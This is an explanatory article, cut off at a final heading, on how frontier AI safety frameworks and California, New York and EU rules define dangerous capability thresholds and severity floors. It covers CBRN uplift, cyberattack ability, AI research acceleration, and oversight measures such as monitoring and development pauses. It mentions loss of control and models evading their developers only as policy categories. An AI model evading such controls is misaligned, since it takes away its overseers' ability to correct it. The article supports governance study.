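# Past Disasters as Yardsticks for Dangerous AI Capabilities

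## What is a capability threshold, and why describe it by past events?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will keep those models from contributing to a catastrophe. These frameworks cover only severe risks, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and state in advance the levels of danger at which the company will add protections. A capability threshold is a description of what a model can do, or help someone do, that triggers stronger safeguards or closer scrutiny. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them.

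Since no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, developers and lawmakers describe the danger largely by comparison with things that already exist or have already happened: a pandemic, a list of pathogens, a death toll, a type of attacker, the tools or the pace of research in a given year. The thing to which a threshold compares a model is its anchor. (The anchoring effect in psychology, in which an arbitrary number pulls a person's estimate towards it, is something else.)

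### The if-then rule

The central rule of every framework with thresholds is that if a model reaches a stated ability, stated safeguards apply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, describes two steps in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without extra protection. If so, the developer asks whether the model, with safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further. The Forum argues that this way a company need not pay for safeguards against an ability that no model has, but has a plan ready when a model gains that ability.

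The second version of the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), published in April, defines two capability levels. High means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. Critical means that a model opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level.

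OpenAI has taken precautions before it was sure that a model had crossed a threshold. When it launched an agent that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, it applied the High safeguards, although it reported in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence of High capability in biology. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security, set monitors on Astra's actions and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet the new controls. Eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a significant share of that work was still on hold, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI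 confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, but still released it on September 3, with stronger protections.

### Abilities, probabilities and floors

Two other kinds of limit appear alongside capability thresholds and are easily confused with them. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A severity floor is the smallest harm that a framework or law counts as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI sets its own at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A capability threshold instead describes something a system can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the example of a system that can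 give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

OpenAI applies the severity floor before it sets capability thresholds, when it decides which areas to track. An area qualifies only if there is a plausible causal path to severe harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, the harm reaches the floor, the harm is "net new" (existing tools could not cause it without advanced AI), and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI then writes the capability thresholds for each area, and the High threshold for biology does not include a number of deaths.

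Another, cruder trigger is the amount of computing power used to train a model. This is simple to measure, but some small models may be dangerous and many large ones harmless. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends it only as a first filter for deciding which models to look at.

### One threshold taken apart

OpenAI's definition of its High threshold for biology and chemistry combines four separate choices. A model reaches the threshold if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create "known biological or chemical threats". The assistance is judged against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

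The threshold covers known threats, such as helping someone make an agent that the world has already seen. Helping to invent a new one falls under Critical. OpenAI fears a rise in the likelihood and frequency of terror attacks by non-state groups using what it calls "known reference-class threats". A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how often a harm occurs or how large it is. The threshold does not specify which cases belong to this class.

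A threshold also includes an actor profile, meaning the skill, money and staff of the person or group the model might help. OpenAI's novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes both complete laymen and trained virologists. OpenAI doesn't specify the novice's money, time or helpers. A novice needs more help from a model than an expert does to reach the same goal, but there are far more novices.

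The comparison uses a dated baseline, meaning the tools available in a fixed year, in this case 2021. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so the novice in the comparison has search engines, textbooks and the scientific software of the time, but no modern chatbot. OpenAI gives this imaginary novice unlimited access to these tools, so information that a patient person could have found anyway doesn't count in a model's favor.

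What remains is uplift, how much more the actor can do with the model than with the comparison tools. One could write it as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with 2021 tools)

OpenAI requires this difference to be "meaningful" but doesn't quantify it. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, observed that the threshold leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Among a million people with the right background, that is the difference between a hundred people and all of them. The objection is fair, but specifying a percentage would only partly answer it, because someone would still have to measure whether a model had reached it. OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how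 a person gets from knowledge to a weapon.

A developer can change each of these four settings separately. One of the two routes to OpenAI's Critical level for biology replaces the novice with an expert and the known agent with a new one, comparable in severity to the most dangerous class of agents listed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). So two companies can cite the same past disaster and still have quite different thresholds, if one has a lone student in mind and the other a funded laboratory.

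### Why the past serves as the measure

A risk threshold would be more direct, since people care about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this and explains why developers mostly don't use risk thresholds. Aviation regulators can set a probability of failure because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. Advanced AI has no comparable record, its failures may be of a kind nobody has seen, and the harm depends on how people and institutions respond, which is hard to model. In its later paper, the Forum adds that aviation safety deals mainly with accidents, whereas much of the risk from AI comes from people who intend harm. When developers do estimate risk numerically, they often rely on expert judgment rather than historical data.

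Suppose a company set its limit at a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. If one expert put the chance for a new model at 1 in 1,000 and another put it at 1 in 1,000,000, the risk would be a hundred times the limit by the first estimate and a tenth of it by the second. The company couldn't use the limit to judge the model until the estimates improved. The Forum's members are the companies that such a limit would bind, so they have an interest in calling it impractical. But the data needed for better estimates are missing, and the Forum does say that risk thresholds would be a more direct basis for decisions if robust estimation methods became available.

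Comparison with the past gets around part of the difficulty. Very roughly, the expected harm from misuse is a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

A capability threshold focuses on the middle factor. The anchor stands in for the last factor, harm, because the harm from a known agent or a past attack has at least been observed. The threshold leaves out the first factor, how many people will try, for which a developer has the least evidence. A laboratory can begin to test the narrower question that remains, which is whether a model can help a particular kind of person do something that others have done before.

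Familiar events also make a threshold easier to explain. Governments already sort disasters by size. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. An official who works with such categories can understand a threshold that refers to a known pathogen without first learning how language models work. This helps because boards and legislators have to approve or enforce these thresholds.

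Past events are least useful for describing thresholds when the harm has little or no precedent. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that significant safeguards may be necessary against "harms that have never been realized". It defines its Critical level as one without ready precedent, yet it uses the CDC's list to explain what Critical means in biology. There is no past disaster to cite for AI systems that speed up AI research, so OpenAI instead compares the model with the productivity of its own researchers in 2024. This comparison gives a date and a pace of work but no measure of harm.

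### Fixed baselines and marginal risk

A comparison with 2021 will mean something different in 2030, when everyone has had powerful models for years. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two ways of handling this. Under a static historical standard, the developer keeps the same point of comparison. Under a marginal risk assessment, the developer assesses what the new model adds to what is already available, including other companies' models.

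Suppose that 1 in 100 attempts at some harmful task succeeded with the tools of the baseline year, that each new model on the market adds one percentage point, and that a developer treats a gain of three points as dangerous. The third model, at 4%, reaches that threshold when compared with the baseline year. But if the developer compares each model only with the one before it, no model ever reaches the threshold, even though the success rate rises from 1% to 6% after five releases. The Forum calls this "risk creep". It also points out that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model without protections, which makes the next model look harmless by comparison.

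The Forum argues that fixed baselines could handicap a careful company whose competitors do not follow them, and that they ignore changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. The first argument gives a company a reason to relax its safeguards, but a rival's carelessness does not make the company's model any safer. The second argument is stronger. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper and easier to use, a novice in 2026 can do more than a novice in 2021 even without AI, and comparing a model's users today with the old baseline would wrongly attribute some of that gain to the model.

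Most developers combine the two approaches or lean towards marginal risk. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compare a model with what is currently available. OpenAI compares it with what was available in 2021 when deciding whether it has crossed a threshold, but can adjust the required safeguards if another company has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It may do so only if it confirms that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly discloses the change, and remains more protective than the other company.

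### From voluntary policies to law

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19 of that year. As GovAI describes it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined levels of capability, matched each with safeguards, and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. Four more joined later, but by December 2025 METR could find only twelve published frameworks.

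By then lawmakers had taken up the format. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Neither text specifies which past event a developer should use as its yardstick. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both sets of rules, repeats the biology threshold from the company's voluntary policy almost word for word, including the references to novices and 2021 tools, but sets it beside a much lower severity floor than the one in that policy.

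The voluntary frameworks have kept changing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company completely rewrote the policy, and Anthropic (2026) now publishes reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models, a step from describing abilities towards estimating risk. The company then revised the policy four more times in under five months. The last revision, version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, which it had written when such abilities were hypothetical.

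## How do the published frameworks compare?

Anthropic uses COVID-19 as its yardstick for the worst biological weapons, and OpenAI uses a US government list of pathogens. Google DeepMind, whose thresholds appear in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), cites neither an event nor a list. None of the three compares a dangerous hacking ability with a past cyberattack.

The tables below cover only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR lists nine other companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. None of the nine is Chinese.

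OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three. Its version 2 dates from April 15, 2025, while Google's version 3.1 dates from April 17, 2026 and Anthropic's version 3.4 from July 8, 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised an approach that "extends beyond" version 2. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and risks that accompanied its next models in November, still used the High and Critical levels. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), a document for regulators published on May 28, mostly repeats the older thresholds for biology and hacking, with a few additions that change how one might read them.

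### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. OpenAI also has two, called High and Critical. Google DeepMind has one Critical Capability Level, its term for a threshold of severe risk.

| Threshold | Event or list named | Actor profile | Dated baseline | Amount of help that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
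| Anthropic, CB-1 | None | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | None stated | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | COVID-19 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | AI models of 2023, given as an example | "Functionally substitute" for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, High | None, only "known" threats | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
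| OpenAI, Critical | The CDC's "Class A" agents | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | None stated | "Enable" the expert to develop a novel threat, or complete the whole process without a human |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | None, only "reference scenarios" | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No year, but a world without generative AI | Uplift that adds "expected harm at severe scale" |

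Anthropic and OpenAI cite a past disaster or a list only for new weapons. Neither company gives an example for known weapons, although there is more history to draw on for these. Readers have to guess which agents OpenAI means by "known" threats and which weapons Anthropic considers to have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI can hardly be leaving out examples to avoid directing attackers to particular agents, since its next threshold cites the CDC's public list.

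A weapon that nobody has built has no death toll, so a company that wants to describe its severity has to compare it to something known, such as COVID-19 or the CDC's list. Neither comparison shows how hard the weapon would be to make, so the company has to express that through the actor profile. For CB-2, Anthropic asks whether a well-funded, well-trained team could use the model in place of one of the few people in the world with the necessary expertise.

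Anthropic puts most of these details in footnotes. The main text of CB-2 refers only to weapons "with potential for catastrophic harm", a "well-resourced team" and a "small number" of specialists. The footnotes give COVID-19, the millions of dollars, the year 2023 and the figure of hundreds. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026, saying it did so "to better track the threat model of concern".

Google DeepMind's threshold refers to scenarios, which can be more detailed than entries on a list of pathogens because they can specify an attacker, an agent and a target together. But an outsider can look up the CDC's list, whereas the wording of Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't describe the scenarios that count, so an outside scientist who disagreed with the company's verdict on a model would not know which attack to argue about.

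CB-1 depends almost entirely on the actor. It describes the people the model might help and the kind of weapon they might obtain, with no event, list, scenario or comparison year. OpenAI's High threshold is similar, except that it refers to 2021.

#### Skill, money and theft

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their less skilled actor in almost the same words, as someone with a basic technical background. Their more capable actors differ, since OpenAI's is a single expert with no stated budget and Anthropic's is a funded team with several trained members. A model that enabled a lone expert to create a novel pathogen could therefore reach OpenAI's Critical level in a case that Anthropic's CB-2 does not describe. The gap is probably small, because a funded team could presumably do at least as much with the same model as a lone expert. It would matter more if the expert still needed one of the rare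 specialists in Anthropic's framework for some part of the work that OpenAI did not count.

Google DeepMind sorts actors by resources. Skill and resources often go together, but a postdoctoral researcher working alone at home has a lot of skill and few resources.

The kind of actor a threshold describes also affects how well a company thinks it should guard the model. RAND, a US research institute, has a scale of security levels for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Google recommends slightly more than level 2 for its biological threshold, partly because the actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for CB-2, which involves a well-funded team. It recommends this for the whole industry and does not commit to following it alone. Google expects its recommended levels to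 do little good unless the whole field adopts them.

#### Known and novel threats

Anthropic and OpenAI both separate known weapons from novel ones. Google DeepMind's threshold would apply to either. The company instead distinguishes attacks by how much harm they could cause, and it now has a lower level, called a Tracked Capability Level, for those that could cause significant but not severe harm.

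The frameworks also differ in which weapons they cover. Google DeepMind's threshold includes radiological and nuclear weapons, the R and N in CBRN. Anthropic's two thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological risks but sets no threshold for them. It gives three reasons in its document for regulators: the necessary knowledge is classified, an attacker would need materials that are hard to get, and nobody can study the question fully outside a classified setting. Nuclear weapons therefore have the least part in these comparisons, though their history of mass killing is perhaps the best documented.

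#### How much help is too much?

None of the companies gives a number for how much help counts, and they don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI's "meaningful" and Anthropic's "significantly" describe degrees of help, while CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a specialist. By Anthropic's wording, a model that halved the specialist's work would not qualify if the team still had to recruit one.

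Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm" requires an estimate of both how much a model helps and how much harm would result. Suppose that two models each raise a novice's chance of making a known chemical agent from 1% to 5%, but the first model's agent would probably kill ten people and the second's ten thousand. Under OpenAI's High threshold, the models look alike because the gain is the same and both agents are known. Under Google DeepMind's, the second model adds a thousand times as much expected harm for the same number of attempts. Google DeepMind's criterion is therefore closer to a risk threshold, and it shares the difficulty that makes developers avoid risk thresholds, which is estimating the harm.

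### Which year counts as "before"?

OpenAI uses 2021 as its comparison year. For CB-2, Anthropic gives "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" might mean. Google DeepMind doesn't name a year, but a footnote defines its baseline for both hacking and biology as one "without generative AI".

The three companies' baselines differ in what counts as uplift. Anthropic's baseline is the end of 2023, when the public could already use GPT-4, so any help GPT-4 could give does not count. OpenAI's is 2021, before ChatGPT but after the 2020 release of GPT-3. Google DeepMind's excludes all generative AI but includes improvements in everything else, so cheaper laboratory equipment does not count as uplift, whereas it can when the baseline is a fixed year. Google DeepMind's baseline is hard to reproduce because search engines now answer questions with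 generative AI, so a tester has to build an artificial internet without it. OpenAI's testers have a similar problem in reconstructing the conditions of 2021.

CB-1 has no stated baseline. Anthropic could judge "significantly help" against a library, a search engine or a competitor's model from last month, and it would reach very different conclusions depending on which it chose.

The following invented example illustrates how much the choice might matter. It gives one actor's chance of success at one harmful task.

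| What the actor can use | Chance of success | Uplift from a new model at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 1% | 9 points |
| Tools of 2021 | 1% | 9 points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 2% | 8 points |
| Best public models today | 9% | 1 point |

The three fixed baselines nearly agree here because I have assumed that the models of 2023 helped little.

That seems roughly right for OpenAI's own products. In April 2025, OpenAI still judged that its most advanced models could not pose severe biological or hacking risks, even without safeguards. Switching from any fixed baseline to today's models changes the result.

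Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compare their models with current tools from the start, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly consider competitors' models later, when they decide what to do about a model that has already met a threshold.

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google frameworks all let the company take competitors into account when judging risk, but under different conditions. OpenAI has to stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors if it considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Google treats competitors' models as one of several factors in judging whether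 the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to add much risk if another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker protections.

Another of Google's factors is the "historical incidence and severity of related events". Protections must be stronger if data suggest that people often try to misuse models at a given capability level, and can be weaker if such attempts are rare. No other part of the three frameworks explicitly ties the strength of misuse safeguards to past incidents. This factor also accounts for the number of attempts, which capability thresholds leave out.

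Google will have the least evidence about misuse when it most needs that evidence, because the first model to reach a new capability level has no history of misuse at that level. Even a year or two without known attacks would reveal little about attacks that might happen once in several decades. A rise in attempted misuse is a good reason to strengthen protections, but an absence of known attempts is a much weaker reason to relax them, partly because a company may not notice attempts that evade its monitoring.

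### Cyberattacks and AI research

No developer in the next table names a past event for either area.

| Developer | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No row in its table of thresholds | AI progress at double the earlier rate, or models that can replace all its researchers and research engineers |
| OpenAI, High | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of important flaws | Like giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant, compared with 2024 |
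| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks, without human guidance | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google | Uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" that adds expected harm at severe scale | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or full automation of any Google team that improves AI |

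For hacking, OpenAI describes how well defended the target is and how little human guidance the model needs, but it doesn't specify an attacker or a year. In OpenAI's document for regulators, the tier that corresponds to High does mention an actor, since it involves substantial uplift to "small organizations". Google DeepMind again refers to the harm and doesn't describe the attacker.

OpenAI has already had to apply its Critical threshold to Astra. *Path to Astra* paraphrases that threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. A model can be at different levels in different areas. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated the later GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking but only High for biology and for AI research.

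For AI research, the frameworks use a past pace of progress as the yardstick instead of a past disaster. OpenAI uses the pace in 2024. Anthropic uses the fastest progress it has observed over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. Version 3.0 of its framework had referred to AI progress between 2018 and 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Google DeepMind refers to "historical rates" without giving dates.

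The required speed-up also differs. An advance that took 20 weeks at the earlier pace would have to take 4 weeks to meet OpenAI's Critical level, and that faster pace would have to last several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, so the same advance would have to take 10 weeks. The comparison is loose because OpenAI measures the time between model generations and Anthropic measures overall progress in capabilities, but Anthropic's threshold is clearly easier to reach.

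Anthropic can also count the threshold as met before it observes the doubling, because its policy applies if the company observes "or expects" it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in a filing on November 10, 2026 that it had judged the threshold met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold, by contrast, applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up progress.

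### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a model gives trained biologists a great deal of help with biological weapons but gives novices little, and everyone agrees on the measurements and disputes only the wording of the thresholds. Whether the model crosses a threshold then depends on whether it helps only with known agents or can also help create new ones.

| Threshold | Known agents only | New agents as well | Undecided |
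|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Probably not met | Probably not met | Whether a biology graduate has only a "basic" background |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Not met | Met if the model replaces a leading specialist and the weapon could rival COVID-19 | Whether large help amounts to replacement |
| OpenAI, High | Probably not met | Probably not met | Whether a little help for novices is "meaningful" |
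| OpenAI, Critical | Not met, unless the model can do all the work itself | Met if the new agent is dangerous enough | What is "comparable" to a Class A agent |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Possibly met | Possibly met | Whether a skilled person with little money counts as "low resourced" |

Whether the model meets CB-1 and High depends largely on what "trained" means. A person with a bachelor's degree in biology is a trained biologist by most standards, but also fits Anthropic's example of a basic technical background, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI would probably count the same person as a novice. If the model greatly helps people with that level of training, it meets both thresholds, but if it greatly helps only people with a doctorate and years of laboratory work, it probably meets neither.

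A model that helps with new agents could reach OpenAI's Critical level without reaching High, because the two levels involve different people and different weapons. It might still fall short of Anthropic's CB-2. OpenAI requires the model to enable an expert to develop the new threat, whereas Anthropic requires it to stand in for a specialist whom even a well-funded team would struggle to recruit. A model that made good biologists much faster but still left them needing such a specialist for one difficult stage would not meet CB-2 as written.

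The gap for known agents is more troubling. OpenAI's High threshold covers novices with known agents and its Critical threshold covers experts with novel ones, so a model that greatly helps experts with known agents meets neither. The lowest biological tier in OpenAI's document for regulators adds to the confusion, because it includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". This could mean that any model that lowers barriers for experts belongs in that tier, even if it lowers them a lot. It could also mean that the tier covers only minor help, which would leave a model that greatly helps experts with known agents without a tier.

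Whether this combination can safely be left out depends on how many trained people would ever attempt an attack. The argument for omitting it is that experts can already do much of the work with known agents, so a model should add little, and that there are far fewer experts than novices. But the imagined model does help experts a lot, and a large effect on a few experts can outweigh a small effect on many novices. If 100 novices attempt an attack and the model raises each one's chance of success by half a percentage point, it adds 0.5 expected successes. If five trained biologists make an attempt and the model raises each one's chance by 30 points, it adds 1.5.

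Google DeepMind's threshold is the only one of the five that might clearly cover this case, because it does not distinguish known agents from new ones or experts from novices. A biologist with a modest budget could count as a low-resourced actor. But if the company takes "resourced" to include training, the biologist might fall outside the profile, and the model would not meet the threshold.

When a framework's wording doesn't settle a question, people inside the company decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final judgment on the risk report. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. Google leaves the decision to what it calls the "appropriate governance function".

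## How many deaths or dollars count as catastrophic?

California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's policy sets its threshold at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, which is at least 40 times as many people and 200 times as much money. The European Union's code of practice gives no figure. The laws also limit how the harm must come about, which can matter more than the number. California's definition would probably exclude a model that helped terrorists kill 3,000 people with hijacked planes, but it would include one that helped them kill 14 people and badly injure 50 with nerve gas.

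### California

Senate Bill 53 became law on September 29, 2025. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's model will "materially contribute" to harm above the floor in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of these things:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
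- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count towards one total, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would be large enough. The bill's definitions don't include "serious injury". Property can be tangible or intangible, but lawmakers exempted lost equity value, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. A cyberattack therefore wouldn't count just because it cut a company's market value by billions of dollars.

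The law's definition sets a minimum severity for the harm but no minimum probability, so a "material" risk might be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

It does have something like a baseline, because a developer can disregard the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). A company therefore cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. This baseline resembles Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI.

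SB 53's floor for catastrophe determines which risks a developer has to address in its published framework. This duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. Its floor for reporting accidents is far lower than its floor for catastrophe. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is hurt, the developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services.

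SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant "mass casualties" (a term the bill did not define) or, in some cases, at least $500 million of damage. In AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the harm could come from a single cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a series of them, and a model could count even if it only gave people precise instructions for an attack. The bill also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, a catch-all that SB 53 lacks.

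### New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed that year, set the floor at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The harm did not have to come from a single incident. Like SB 1047, the bill prohibited a release that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

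Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and that the compromise replaced much of the text.

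The amending bill, printed by the New York State Senate (2026) in January, adopts California's definition almost word for word, including the 50 people, the single incident and the three kinds of conduct. Its new list of requirements omits the ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours against California's 15 days. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's threshold thus fell from 100 people to 50 because the state copied California's text, apparently without anyone there reconsidering how many deaths make a catastrophe.

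### The European code

The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets them decide how much harm counts as catastrophic. Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, set its own criteria for what is acceptable, and justify those criteria. The chapter suggests expressing the estimate as a percentage range multiplied by a range of damage in euros, but it leaves both ranges blank.

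The chapter doesn't set a number of deaths at which a risk becomes unacceptable, but it does give figures for other things. It describes the outside hackers a company should protect its models against as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A company has ten days to report even a single death in which its model was involved, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

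### Why OpenAI has two floors

OpenAI says it set a high bar in its Preparedness Framework so that the most severe risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators, instead includes risks of "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" of property damage or losses from a single incident.

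OpenAI attributes the difference to the documents' purposes. The one for regulators meets the laws' baseline requirements, whereas the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks and "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". A company subject to SB 53 has to use the state's definition somewhere, but not in every document. Enforceability may be another reason to keep the documents separate, though OpenAI doesn't mention it. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, so a promise in that framework is enforceable in a way that a promise in a voluntary policy may not be.

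The lower floor has little effect on when OpenAI adds protections, because the two documents share their main capability thresholds for biology and hacking, and those thresholds don't include a death toll. The document for regulators also covers harmful manipulation and a broader category of loss of control, but it does so because the EU code requires every signatory to consider those risks, not because of the lower floor.

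OpenAI's figure also differs from the threshold in SB 53, the law it is meant to satisfy, which counts deaths and serious injuries together. OpenAI's covers only deaths. An attack that killed 15 people and seriously injured 200 would be well above California's threshold but below OpenAI's. The difference is probably loose drafting, since OpenAI promises in the same document to manage catastrophic risks "as defined under" California's law and introduces the figure with "including", which leaves room for other harms.

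Anthropic also keeps its legal obligations in separate documents, but its main policy sets no numerical minimum for catastrophic harm. A footnote in version 3.4 says that "catastrophic risk" has its "plain meaning" and refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The footnote gives SB 53 as an example of a law whose definition the policy does not adopt.

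Anthropic used to give figures. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the company's first policy, from 2023, which gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of large-scale devastation. OpenAI's current minimum is almost the same. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which refers to "catastrophic damages", is harder to interpret without the figures. If the phrase meant the destabilization of global systems, hardly any known chemical weapon would qualify, so Anthropic presumably means something smaller.

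| Text | People | Money | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million | Weapons, attacks on infrastructure, crimes by a model, or comparable harms |
| RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Weapons, or crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention |
| SB 53, and RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident of three specified kinds |
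| EU code of practice | None | None | The company sets and justifies its own criteria |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | One incident |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None | None | "Plain meaning" of catastrophic |

### Five past disasters against the floors

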